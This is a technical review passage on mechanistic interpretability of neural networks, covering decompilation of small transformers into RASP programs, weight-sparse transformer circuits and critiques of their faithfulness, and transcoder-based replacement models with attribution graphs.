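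At this stage, the program is little more than a copy of the weights in another notation.

### Making the program short

The second step removes whatever the behaviour doesn't depend on. Huang and colleagues attach an adjustable gate to each connection and train the gates to close as many connections as possible while keeping the output close to the original. A closed connection delivers a constant, which training also sets to preserve the original output. They start with connections between whole components and then move on to individual routes, so they never have to write out the millions of lines.

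They then try to replace the remaining learned tables and functions with named operations from a small library. One operation selects the position just before the current one, another selects positions where two variables match, and a third keeps only the largest entry in a list. If nothing in the library works, they simplify a table by pushing its entries towards zero and whole numbers. They leave an MLP function as it is and study examples of its inputs and outputs.

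They measure success by the share of inputs on which the program and the network make the same prediction at every position that counted in training. Decompilation succeeds if some program matches the network on at least 90% of inputs, and they choose the shortest program that does. They say they set the threshold by common sense.

The program with 16,201,616 lines came from a network that finds the most frequent letter in a string. That program shrank to three lines, which compute each letter's share of the string, use the shares as scores, and turn the scores into a prediction. The program from a one-layer network for the same task shrank from 56 lines to the same three.

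### A program that copies a string

Another network learned to copy a string in which no token occurs twice. It has two layers with one head each. With the variables renamed and the details of the markers left out, its program is:

```
previous = aggregate(select(positions, positions, one before), tokens)
match    = select(tokens, previous, ==)
next     = aggregate(match, tokens)
scores   = next + (a constant preference for the end marker)
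```

The first line notes at every position which token came just before it. The second looks for a position where that noted token equals the current token, and the third reads the token there. Suppose the input is 7 3 9 followed by a separator, and the network has to write 7 3 9 and then stop:

| Current token | Position found | Output |
|---|---|---|
| separator | the 7, which follows the start marker | 7 |
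| 7 | the 3, which follows the first 7 | 3 |
| 3 | the 9, which follows the first 3 | 9 |
| 9 | the separator, which follows the first 9 | end marker |

The separator needs a special rule that matches it to the start marker. In the last row, the program has no ordinary token to copy, so its constant preference for the end marker determines the output.

The program matched the network on 94% of test inputs. It uses the same induction mechanism that Redwood Research tested in a language model, but without the extra information that the language model's heads used. The copying network had only two heads and performed only one task.

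The program also works on inputs of any length, while a circuit for the same task would need a separate connection from every position where the next token might be.

### How much of a program is readable

In the published programs, named operations from the library replaced 34% of the learned tables in select lines, 30% of those that produce scores, and 19% of the MLP functions. The rest still contain values from training, which a person has to interpret.

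In some cases this is easy. One network learned which symbols can come next in a string of parentheses nested at most four deep. Its program computes the shares of opening parentheses, closing parentheses and start markers, and passes them to an MLP function that nothing in the library matched. From examples, Huang and colleagues inferred that the function allows another opening parenthesis if

opening − closing < 4 × start markers

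A string has only one start marker, so the network can use the marker's share to determine the share of a single symbol. The function allows a closing parenthesis if there are more opening than closing ones, and allows the string to end if the two counts are equal. A programmer could now write this function by hand, but Huang and colleagues report the 99% match for a program that still contains the trained version.

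Swapping in named operations left the average match unchanged at 95%, but some programs lost accuracy. For a network that took three separate majority votes on interleaved strings of bits, the match fell from 92% of inputs to 80%. For one of the counting networks, it fell from 94% to 86%. Neither of these more readable programs would meet the 90% threshold.

### Which networks could be decompiled

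Huang and colleagues trained their networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. They counted a network as generalising if it was at least 90% accurate on the longest inputs. At least one network generalised on eight of the eleven algorithmic tasks, including sorting, counting and several kinds of copying. The method decompiled the networks that generalised but failed on those that did not, including every network trained on the other three tasks: copying strings with repeated symbols, binary addition, and deciding whether a string contains an even number of 1s.

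They also trained networks on 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule, such as strings of parentheses nested at most four deep. The networks for 14 of these languages generalised, and the method decompiled nine of the 14. It failed on the three that did not generalise, though one narrowly missed the threshold with an accuracy of 88.3%.

The link between generalising and decompiling was weaker across ten networks per task, each trained from a different random starting point. On a task of copying strings in which no pair of neighbouring tokens repeats, all ten networks generalised but only seven could be decompiled. On the interleaved majority task, none generalised, yet the method decompiled two.

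When decompilation succeeded, different networks trained on the same task often gave the same program. All ten networks for the most-frequent-letter task did, even though pruning had left seven different sets of connections. But a network's program can change during training while its performance stays about the same. Partway through training, one network for the neighbouring-pairs task matched the two tokens of a pair separately and added the results. By the end, its MLP combined three tokens into a single variable and used that to find the match.

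### What a failure means

Huang and colleagues see the failures as a finding about the networks. They had reason to expect failures, because earlier researchers had conjectured that transformers generalise to longer inputs when a short RASP program solves the task. A network that doesn't generalise has probably learned a collection of rules of thumb, in which case there is no short program to find.

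Some of the researchers' other results support this. With their original layer normalisation kept, most of the networks that had failed still needed a large share of their connections to reach a 90% match, so the difficulty of replacing normalisation with fixed weights doesn't fully explain those failures. The researchers also took six networks that performed the task almost perfectly on inputs up to length 50 but poorly on longer ones, and required a match only on the shorter inputs. Three could now be decompiled, but the other three still had a match close to zero once their normalisation was replaced with fixed weights.

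Alternatively, the method may work only where the mechanism is simple in a particular way. The best evidence for this is the five formal languages on which it failed even though the networks were 100% accurate at every length tested. All five failures were due to layer normalisation. For one of these languages, theory predicts that a close relative of D-RASP can't express it. But another was the language of parentheses nested at most three deep, and the method succeeded at depths of two, four and twelve. Changing one number in the rule for depth four makes it work for depth three, so a short program for the task exists. The network may have learned something else, or the method may have missed what it learned. Huang and colleagues accept that the method can fail on a network that does implement a short program, though they consider this uncommon.

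The length of a program also depends on the language it is written in. The modular addition network has a compact description in sines and cosines, but the D-RASP library doesn't include them, so decompiling the network would probably leave its MLP unexplained. A failed decompilation therefore shows only that this search found no short program in this language, and the network may still have a simple mechanism.

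On either reading, the method is of little use for networks that fail on longer inputs, although their mistakes are what someone might most want to predict. Even the three programs that matched their networks on short inputs stopped matching on longer ones, so they can't explain why the networks fail there.

### Language models

Huang and colleagues did not apply the method to large language models. They think a short RASP program probably could not express a whole language model, because the training data covers so much, including grammar and facts about the world. Lillicrap and Kording's point about balloons is similar. Huang and colleagues consider it plausible that language models contain short programs for individual tasks, since induction heads in real language models work much like the copying program, but they leave this for future work.

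Layer normalisation may be less of an obstacle than it seems, because other researchers have fine-tuned trained language models to work with a fixed version of it, with little loss in performance. Most current models encode position differently from GPT-2, and the method would still need to handle those encodings. It would also have to prune a far larger program, since the largest networks that Huang and colleagues decompiled had four layers, a third as many as GPT-2 small.

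## Do networks trained with sparse weights yield circuits that can stand in for them?

Trained networks are hard to take apart partly because each neuron connects to thousands of others. Researchers can try to avoid this by training a network with few connections from the start. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this with small language models at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They hoped that a neuron with few connections would have to do one simple job, which would make the circuits small enough to read in full.

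### Training with few connections

The models have roughly the GPT-2 design and learned to predict Python code. After each step, the training program keeps the largest weights in each weight matrix and sets the rest to zero. It keeps all the weights at first, then gradually fewer, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Ordinary networks, in which almost every weight is nonzero, are called dense.

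The models also have one dense table, which scores every possible next token from the current token alone. With this table, the sparse weights don't have to store common token pairs, and the table's entries are easy to interpret.

The team wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two next tokens. For example, it must close a string with the right kind of quotation mark, or decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two.

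### Cutting the network down to a circuit

For each task, the team searched for the smallest set of nodes that could perform it. A node is a single MLP neuron, one channel of an attention head, or a point where a layer reads or writes one channel of the residual stream. A channel is one number in a list of activations. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. These nodes are much smaller than the whole attention heads in the indirect-object circuit.

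The search gives each node an on-off switch and adjusts the switches to reduce both the task loss and the number of nodes left on. The usual target was a loss of 0.15, which means giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. At every token position, switched-off nodes stay at their average activation over the pretraining data. The team also rescales the circuit's final scores before measuring the loss, and says it is unclear whether this is principled in general.

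Averaging over the pretraining data is stricter than averaging over the task's own prompts. Every prompt in the quotation mark task contains an open string, so an average over those prompts would preserve that fact in the deleted nodes, and the circuit would not need to detect it. An average over Python code in general preserves much less, so the circuit has to supply the rest.

Swaps between paired prompts don't test how the model handles whatever the two prompts share. In one task, the model must remember whether a variable holds a set or a string. Both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so a circuit can pass even if it lacks the part that copies the name. Early experiments with such swaps produced circuits that scored well but were unsatisfying.

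A test that freezes a node at its average is still easier to pass than one that resamples it, and Gao and colleagues concede that their circuits are not fully faithful by the standard of causal scrubbing. They argue that the difference is tolerable because unnatural activations should harm performance much more often than they help it.

### A circuit that closes strings

The clearest circuit decides whether a string that began with `("` or `('` should end with `")` or `')`. Each of these pairs of characters is a single token. The circuit works as follows:

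1. The embedding marks an opening double quote in one channel of the residual stream and an opening single quote in another. These are channels 205 and 207.
2. Two neurons in the first MLP layer, numbers 863 and 2790, respond to the quotes. One detects double quotes and the other detects single quotes.
3. The MLP layer writes to two more channels. Channel 985 is positive for either quote. Channel 460 is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
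4. In layer 10, attention head 82 uses channel 985 to find the opening quote and copies the value of channel 460 from there. The last token's query is a positive constant, so the head looks for a quote regardless of what that token is.
5. The head writes the result to channel 83. A positive value favours `")` and a negative value favours `')`.

With 1s and 0s in place of the trained values, the calculation is:

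```
is_double = (tokens == '("')
is_single = (tokens == "('")
any_quote = is_double + is_single
type      = is_double - is_single
opened_by = average of type, weighted towards any_quote = 1
```

Suppose the text has five tokens so far, and the head gives a raw score of 5 to the opening quote and 0 to each of the other four. The quote's share of the attention is *e*^5 / (*e*^5 + 4), or about 97%. The head therefore writes about 0.97 if the opening quote is double and about −0.97 if it is single.

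The published circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Its two neurons and two attention channels have 41 edges in total, so most of their connections are not used in this task. On the pretraining data, channel 83 is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. The team picked this node as a good example, and others have less consistent meanings.

The team also checked the claim about the query by fixing it at a constant on all the pretraining data. This raised the loss by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 for setting the query to zero, so the constant is a close but inexact substitute. The explanation of this circuit is probably detailed enough for someone to write a working version by hand, as with the curve detectors, but the main test used the trained weights.

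### Smaller circuits at a high price

To test whether sparsity made the difference, the team compared sparse and dense models that predicted the pretraining data about equally well. At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller on average. These circuits were sufficient for the tasks, since they still performed well with everything else frozen, and necessary in the sense that freezing only their nodes severely damaged the full model's performance.

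Most circuits are much larger than the one for closing strings. In Gao and colleagues' main comparison, the average circuit had from several hundred to a few thousand edges, depending on the model. The team chose three circuits because they looked simple and spent about a day interpreting each by hand. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) acknowledges that large parts of the models' computation remain uninterpreted. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) provide some evidence beyond individual circuits. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, they found that short descriptions of single weights held up more often in sparse models than in dense ones.

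With the total number of parameters fixed, setting more weights to zero makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same improves both. But the team struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Graphics processors are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights waste most of that capacity. The team doesn't expect sparse models of this kind ever to match the most capable dense ones.

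### Using a circuit to predict mistakes

The second circuit determines whether a list is closed with `]` or `]]`. One attention head detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the tokens so far. A high average indicates a nested list and makes a later head favour `]]`.

If this is right, the model should make two kinds of mistake. Stray opening brackets earlier in the file should raise the average and make a flat list look nested, while a very long nested list should lower the average and look flat. For example, two opening brackets among 10 tokens average 0.2, but two among 40 average 0.05, which is below the 0.1 for one among 10.

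Both attacks worked. An unmatched bracket in a code comment made the model close a flat list with `]]`, and long nested lists made the unpruned model choose `]`. This explanation predicted mistakes that nobody had yet looked for, whereas the circuits for indirect objects failed to reproduce most of the mistakes GPT-2 small makes.

The description still does not fully account for the model's bracket counting. To simplify it, the researchers removed some components they considered redundant and rescaled others to compensate. The 11 attention channels and 48 neurons they left out have 1,217 edges between them, compared with 283 for the channels they described. They checked that the omitted parts were redundant, because rescaling can hide a mechanism that the explanation has missed.

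### Circuits that do what their network does not

A small circuit with a low loss can also be misleading. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained sparse two-layer models on simple stories and pruned them in nearly the same way. The main result mostly held up. The sparse models all had smaller circuits than a dense model on two of three tasks, and two of the three did on the third. The circuits also looked interpretable. Drori then compared the circuits with the networks they came from.

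In one experiment, Drori pruned a model for a nonsensical task. The original task was to continue "when rita went to the woods," with "she", or with "he" if the name was male. The altered task replaced "she" with "when" and "he" with "is". Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did the altered task with more than 95% accuracy. The original task needed about 10 nodes, so the altered one was harder, but 30 nodes is still very few.

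This is possible because some contributions to a network's output cancel each other. Suppose four nodes contribute +3, −2, +1 and −4 to the preference for "she" over "he". The total is −2, so the model predicts "he". Deleting the last node changes the total to +2, and the model predicts "she". With thousands of nodes to choose from, a search can find deletions that produce a prediction the full network would not make.

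Other circuits did a sensible task, but not in the way the full model did it. In the full model, one attention head attended strongly to the earlier name. In the circuit, it spread its attention evenly over all tokens, and worked only because the remaining value channels responded almost exclusively to names. Some nodes also had a different role in the circuit. One identified questions there, but in the full model its activation at the end of a sentence did not indicate whether the sentence was a question.

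Drori also tested whether circuits generalise as the model does. In prompts such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", the next word should be "him", referring to the first person. Drori pruned using only prompts in which the two people had opposite genders. A circuit can solve these by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's, but only the first rule works when both people have the same gender. The full model was right on 89% of opposite-gender prompts and 81% of same-gender ones. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, but many of the resulting circuits followed the wrong rule and gave the correct pronoun almost no probability on same-gender prompts, even though pruning had changed only the switches.

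Part of the problem comes from layer normalisation. Pruning shrinks the residual stream, so dividing by its size magnifies whatever remains. If a circuit writes 0.5 in the right direction and the stream's size falls from 10 to 1, the normalised contribution rises from 0.05 to 0.5. Holding the divisor at its full-model value made the circuits much larger. This change improved generalisation to same-gender prompts in one model but worsened it in a smaller one.

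### How far the criticism reaches

Drori replaced deleted activations with zero instead of their average because this usually gave smaller circuits. Drori later thought that averages might have given more faithful circuits, though with about 100 nodes for a task as simple as choosing a pronoun. One commenter on Drori's post was surprised that zeros gave smaller circuits, having generally found the opposite, but considered the evidence that nodes change their behaviour very clear. The experiments therefore do not establish that the published Python circuits are wrong, but they weaken the argument that unnatural activations rarely make a circuit look better than it is.

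The necessity test can show that the full model needs certain nodes, but those nodes may do something different once the rest of the network is frozen. The bracket circuit has better support because its predictions held in the unpruned model. Drori likewise blames the pruning method and draws no conclusion about whether sparse training is promising.

Pruning for low task loss rewards a circuit for correct answers, even when the network would answer differently. Pruning to match the network's own outputs would remove the incentive to find nonsense circuits, but a circuit could still match on the prompts used for pruning and fail on others. Another commenter, who had seen similar problems in related work, suggested letting an opponent choose which of the excluded nodes to delete, so that a circuit relying on a convenient combination of deletions would fail. This resembles the adversarial version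 of causal scrubbing. The commenter warned that the opponent needs limits, or it could break faithful circuits by exploiting noise.

### Carrying the findings back to dense networks

Most people who want to understand a language model have a dense one. Gao and colleagues tried to connect sparse and dense models by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one. Before each attention and MLP step, a pair of maps called a bridge translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back.

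Training penalises errors in these translations. It also runs hybrids that start in one model and finish in the other, and penalises any difference between their output and the dense model's. A four-layer model has eight attention and MLP steps, so there are 256 ways to assign the steps to the two models, but training covers only the hybrids that switch models once.

The team tested the bridges by changing one channel in a sparse model and translating the change into the dense model. In a prompt with a double-quoted string, they moved the channel for quote type towards its value for a single quote. The dense model's probability of closing with a single quote rose steeply. In a second test, they changed a channel that distinguishes lines such as `while True`, which need a colon, from lines such as `return True`, which don't. The effect was in the right direction but weaker than in the first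 test.

These results are preliminary because they concern only two hand-picked channels and one four-layer dense model. They indicate that the dense model stores similar information where the bridge can access it, but not that it computes this information with similar neurons. A bridged sparse model is also a trained substitute, so an explanation of it applies to the dense model only as far as the two correspond.

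A newer method starts from the dense model's own weights. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate each weight table *W* by a product *AB*, where most entries of *A* and *B* are zero. Between the two tables is a new set of units, each of which reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. The method chooses the entries to minimise the average of

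‖*hW* − *hAB*‖²

over sample activations *h*, with a limit on the number of nonzero entries. Replacing single tables this way, in models of up to 27 billion parameters, was as accurate as training a substitute and used less than 1% of the data.

When the team replaced all 48 attention and MLP tables in GPT-2 small, the errors accumulated, and they had to retrain the nonzero entries. They trained these entries to predict text correctly rather than to match the original model's outputs. They also scored each circuit against the replacement it came from, so a good score does not by itself show that the circuit matches the original network.

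Removing weights from a trained network may not simplify its computation. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that pruning a trained image classifier divided its weights into more separate groups, but the circuits for recognising each class were no smaller and overlapped as much as before. The simpler circuits in OpenAI's models may therefore depend on keeping the weights sparse during training. If so, they may belong to a different solution from the one a dense network finds.

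In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao describes having to train a new model as a downside he accepts because the circuits are so clean. If the goal is to understand the new model, the only downside is the computing power it takes, but someone who began with a dense model also risks explaining the wrong mechanism. Small changes in architecture switched networks from one method of modular addition to another, and forcing 999 weights in 1,000 to zero is a much larger change.

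There is some evidence that sparse and dense models work alike. The same tokens are hard for both to predict, about as consistently as for two dense models trained from different starting points. The attack with long lists also works on dense models of similar ability, so studying the sparse model revealed a weakness in models that nobody had reverse-engineered. But a dense model could average over its brackets using quite different components and still have that weakness.

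## How much of a language model's behaviour does a replacement model reproduce?

A replacement model keeps most of an existing dense network but swaps some parts, usually the MLP layers, for trained components that are easier to interpret. An explanation of the replacement model applies to the original only as far as the two correspond.

### Sparse autoencoders

The new components grew out of sparse autoencoders, which became popular for studying language models in 2023. A sparse autoencoder takes a list of activations *x* from one place in a network, turns it into a much longer list of features *a*, and tries to recover *x* from them:

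*a* = *f*(W_enc · *x*)

*x̂* = W_dec · *a*

The function *f* sets small or negative values to zero. Training brings *x̂* close to *x* while penalising active features, so only a few features are active on any one token. Many features respond to something a person can recognise, such as Chinese text.

To measure what the autoencoder misses, researchers can feed *x̂* back into the network in place of *x* and see how much worse it predicts text. The rise in loss is hard to judge by itself, so in 2024 OpenAI converted it into training compute. When GPT-4 ran on activations that a sparse autoencoder had reconstructed, it predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute. That is a large drop for a substitution at one point in the network. Loss also measures only how well a model predicts text overall, and two models can have the same loss while making different predictions.

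### Transcoders

A sparse autoencoder describes what a network represents at one point but not how the network computes it. A transcoder uses the same two steps to predict the output of an MLP layer from its input, so it can take that layer's place. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained a cross-layer version, in which features also contribute to the outputs of later MLP layers. For layer *l*, it computes

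*a*(*l*) = JumpReLU(W_enc(*l*) · *x*(*l*))

*ŷ*(*l*) = sum over layers *k* from 1 to *l* of W_dec(*k* → *l*) · *a*(*k*)

where *x*(*l*) is the residual stream and *ŷ*(*l*) approximates the MLP's real output, *y*(*l*). JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise replaces it with 0. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, 0.8 stays 0.8 and 0.3 becomes 0.

Training minimises the sum of two terms:

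reconstruction error = sum over layers of ‖*ŷ*(*l*) − *y*(*l*)‖²

sparsity penalty = λ · sum over features *i* of tanh(*c* · ‖W_dec,*i*‖ · *a_i*)

The tanh function is 0 for an inactive feature and approaches 1 for a strongly active one, so the penalty roughly counts active features. The settings λ and *c* control how strict the penalty is.

The team at the AI company Anthropic trained cross-layer transcoders on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024. The largest transcoder for the research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active on each token. Its normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5%, where 0 would be a perfect copy. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active on each token, and an error of 21.7%.

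### Half of the predictions

Ameisen and colleagues built the replacement model by substituting the transcoder's output for the output of every MLP layer. A replacement with 10 million features gave the same most likely next token as the original 18-layer model on 50% of test prompts.

The team took prompts from a public collection of text and kept only those on which the original model predicted the next token correctly with less than 80% confidence. The confidence limit removes easy cases, so the match rate on ordinary text would probably be higher. Because the original was right on every prompt, the test cannot measure whether the replacement repeats the original's mistakes. The GPT-2 circuits for indirect objects mostly failed to repeat that model's mistakes. The test also compares only the top token. If the original gives a token a probability of 70% and the replacement gives it 35%,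 they still match as long as the replacement gives no other token a higher probability.

The replacement model also keeps the original's attention heads, with their trained weights, so the 50% figure measures only how well the transcoders replace the MLP layers.

Small errors can build up because the transcoders are trained on activations from the original model, but in the replacement model each layer receives the slightly wrong outputs of the layers before it. Using more features raised the match rate, and cross-layer transcoders did better than per-layer ones, which write only to their own layer.

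### A perfect match on one prompt

To study a particular prompt, the team builds a local replacement model, which adds error nodes to correct the transcoders' mistakes so that its output exactly matches the original model's. For example, if an MLP layer writes 5.0 to one channel of the residual stream and the transcoder writes 4.4, an error node adds the missing 0.6. The team also fixes the attention patterns and the layer normalisation denominators at the values they had in the original model on this prompt.

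This match isn't evidence for the explanation, because it would hold for any transcoder. If the transcoder had output 0, the error node would have added 5.0. The correction is also specific to the prompt, so adding the same 0.6 on another prompt could make the output worse.

The local model is useful because it makes the effects of features on one another easy to calculate. With attention and normalisation fixed, the total input to each feature is a sum of separate contributions (plus any constants). The contribution of feature *s* to feature *t* is

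A(*s* → *t*) = *a_s* · *w*(*s* → *t*)

where *a_s* is the activation of *s* and *w*(*s* → *t*) is the strength of the connection on this prompt. An attribution graph shows these contributions as edges that lead from the prompt's tokens, through features and error nodes, to the predicted token.

For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku contains several parallel routes. One computes the last digit from the 6 and the 9, using features that act like entries in a lookup table. Others estimate the size of the sum. Later features combine the estimate of roughly 92 with the last digit of 5 to get 95.

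A graph like this records one calculation rather than a general rule for adding two numbers. In their section of a joint review, Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen compare it to an execution trace, the list of steps a program took on one run. Other researchers have found evidence that language models arrange numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometry, much as the modular addition network does. Transcoders can break this kind of structure into many features, so the graph shows a lookup table even though a shorter description may exist.

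### How much of a graph is error

Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so nobody can trace a calculation back past them. Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much this matters. For both, they take the absolute values of the edge weights and rescale the weights into each node to add up to 1.

- The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that goes back to the prompt's tokens, where the rest goes back to error nodes.
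- The completeness score is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from features or tokens, with more weight for nodes that influence the output more.

Suppose a graph is a chain in which every node gets 80% of its input from the previous node and 20% from an error node. Its completeness score is 0.8 however long the chain is. But its replacement score falls as the chain gets longer, from 0.8² = 0.64 for two steps to 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41 for four, because it counts only routes that contain no error nodes.

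In one published example, the model predicts "telephone" after "Examiner interviews are available via". The graph built with cross-layer transcoders has a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With per-layer transcoders, the scores are 0.78 and 0.37. Shorter routes through the cross-layer graph probably explain much of the difference in replacement score. On another prompt, the average route had 2.3 steps with cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 with per-layer ones.

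Those scores describe a single prompt. For GPT-2 as a whole, the joint review gives a replacement score of 0.723 with one type of per-layer transcoder. Further training brought the replacement model's predictions closer to the original's, reducing the KL divergence from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score fell slightly, to 0.705. A replacement model can therefore behave more like the original without its graphs explaining more of the calculation.

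Complete graphs are also too large to read. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so researchers remove the less important nodes and count what they removed as error. For a prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87. The score fell to 0.70 at the default setting, which kept 55 nodes, and to 0.58 at a stricter setting, which kept 27.

Some graphs consist mostly of error nodes. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for malicious software that a user had disguised by scrambling its spelling and capital letters. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the team could not trace what had triggered the refusal.

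### Changing a feature and checking the effect

The team tests graphs by changing features in the original model. In the addition example, it reversed the features for a number ending in 6, setting their activations to the negative of their usual values. The model then answered 98, which keeps the tens digit and has the last digit of 9 + 9. This result was partly luck, since reversing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, and by the same reasoning it should have given 92.

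In a broader test on 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs and measured the effect on later features. The graphs' ranking of these effects matched the measured ranking fairly well, with a correlation of 0.72 (1 would mean identical rankings). Part of this agreement is almost guaranteed, because the test holds attention fixed, so the direct effect of one feature on another follows from the same weights that the team used to draw the edge. Testing whether the effect carries on to a third feature is more informative.

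The strictest comparison is to make the same change in the local replacement model and the original model, then compare how their activations shift. One layer after the change, the shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Most of this error comes from the direction of the shift, because with a cosine similarity of 0.8, even a shift of ideal length would have an error of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36.

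The differences grew considerably over later layers, and the shifts differed more in size than in direction. The team suspects that fixing the divisors in layer normalisation is part of the cause. Larger transcoders, which match the original's predictions more often, responded slightly less faithfully to changes. The match rate alone can therefore be misleading, since a transcoder can learn to reproduce a layer's output by a different mechanism.

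The team's case studies used a less strict test. The researchers usually changed a group of related features at once, chose the layers where the change had the most effect, and checked whether the result went in the expected direction. They often had to push features well below zero to change the model's answer. They think this was necessary because the features capture only part of each mechanism.

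### What the graphs leave out about attention

Fixing the attention shares means the graph doesn't show how the model computes them. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" directly to the prediction, but it doesn't show that the model attended to "Sally" because that word follows an earlier "Aunt", which is the main step in induction. Causal scrubbing had already tested that step in a two-layer model.

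The same problem occurs with multiple-choice questions. The model was asked when the Second World War ended and chose option B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to the letter B in the question but did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

Ameisen and colleagues suggest explaining attention through pairs of features, one at the attending position and one at the position attended to. With about 100 active features at each position, this gives about 10,000 feature pairs for every pair of positions. According to the joint review, later work extended attribution graphs to cover attention, but nobody had reproduced the method on openly available models when the review was written. A complete substitute for the model would also have to replace the attention heads, which extending the graphs does not do.

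In a companion paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the Anthropic team estimated that its graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it tried. The published case studies come from these successes, so they don't show how the method performs on a typical prompt.

### An agreement rate of 98.7%

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report a much higher match rate in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, a study of how language models store and retrieve facts about a user. They used per-layer transcoders with Qwen-3 0.6B, which has 600 million parameters. The replacement model's top token matched the original's on 98.7% of prompts.

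These results are not directly comparable, so they do not show that replacement models improved from 50% to nearly 100%. Mao and colleagues used 50 prompts for each of three tasks, so their rate corresponds to 148 matches out of 150. All the prompts followed fixed templates, and they compared only one token in each. In one task, the model had just four options: to add, update or delete a memory, or do nothing. The Anthropic team excluded predictions that the model made with high confidence, but Mao and colleagues did not.

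The average KL divergence in the test was 0.0004, 500 times smaller than the 0.20 for GPT-2 after further training, though the models and prompts were different. It is unclear from the description of the test whether the researchers included the error corrections, which would make a near-perfect match almost automatic.

Despite the high agreement, the study did not explain how the model handled the facts themselves. Ablating the ten main features of the proposed circuit had no more detectable effect than ablating random ones when the task was to extract facts or answer questions from them. Mao and colleagues conclude that the small model has no detectable circuit for this content, and cite the 98.7% agreement as evidence that the transcoders are not at fault. That argument is weak if the corrections were in place, because the agreement would then be little evidence of how well the transcoders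 work.

### Replacing layers in an image generator

Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, left the corrections out when they tested FLUX.1[schnell], which turns random noise into an image in four steps. Its early blocks process the image and the text prompt in separate streams. The researchers replaced 32 MLP layers at once, one for each stream in the first 16 blocks, and kept all the attention layers and the remaining 41 blocks unchanged.

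Over 512 prompts, the final activations of the original and the replacement, just before the conversion to pixels, had an average cosine similarity of 0.78. In the examples shown, the replacement's images have the same overall layout, objects and style, but differ in textures, small objects and sharp edges. The 0.78 is not comparable with the 50% for the language model, because an image can be partly right, while a next token either matches or doesn't.

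Even with error corrections, the match was not quite perfect in practice. When Mazur and colleagues used the corrected version for the first of the four steps, the final result had an average similarity of 0.985, because tiny rounding differences grew over the remaining steps.

Their graphs each explain a single feature, and they explain text features better than image features. Earlier features account for 84% of a text feature's input but only 46% of an image feature's. For image features, another 30% comes from error nodes, which here include contributions the search had not traced further.

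The graphs were still useful for changing the generator's behaviour. When asked for a white stop sign, FLUX usually drew a red one. Across eight prompts for objects in unusual colours, it used the requested colour in 36.2% of images. Suppressing a feature for red and three related features from its graph raised this to 82.1%. A simpler method chose the three features by how often they were active together with the red feature. It gave 76.7%, which was not significantly different. However, suppressing the features chosen from the graph destroyed the object in 13.8% of images, compared with 21.7% for the simpler method.

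### Features that are neurons in disguise

Transcoders are worth using only if their features are better units than the network's own neurons. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 publicly available transcoders for the Gemma, Qwen and Llama model families and found that many features are close copies of single neurons. They called a feature a neuron feature if both its input and output directions closely matched those of one neuron.

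Neuron features are a minority of a transcoder's features, but they are active more than ten times as often as the others. In the late layers of Google's Gemma models, they accounted for 58% of all feature activity in the smallest model and 83% in the largest. They were much rarer in early layers.

The non-neuron features depended more on chance. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a transcoder with about 32,000 features twice from different starting points, about 9,800 features had a close match in the second run, and about 7,600 of those were neuron features. The non-neuron features also poorly predicted how the MLP layer responds to small changes in its input. They may still represent recognisable concepts, but they are less likely to correspond to steps in the original calculation.

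The researchers then built a replacement model from the neurons themselves. For each token, they kept only the most active neurons in a layer and passed their combined output through one trained table of weights. This model's predictions were closer to the original's than those of a model with transcoders, although it reconstructed the MLP outputs less accurately. So part of what transcoders learn improves the reconstruction without bringing the model's behaviour closer to the original's. Figures such as 11.5% and 21.7% are therefore a poor guide to how much behaviour a replacement model preserves.

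Without the trained table, the pruned neurons performed badly, as they had in Anthropic's experiments. Transcoders still have some advantages over neurons. For common two-word phrases, the best-matching transcoder feature was most active on the phrase itself in 75.6% of cases, while the best-matching neuron almost never was. When neurons are most active, they are about as easy to interpret as transcoder features, but their weaker activity mixes more meanings. Some of the transcoders also produced graphs with higher replacement scores than the neurons did.

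### Interference weights

An attribution graph covers one prompt, but rebuilding a model requires connections that hold for every prompt. Researchers can calculate a virtual weight between two features from the transcoder alone:

V(*s*, *t*) = (sum of the output directions of *s* in the layers before *t*) · (input direction of *t*)

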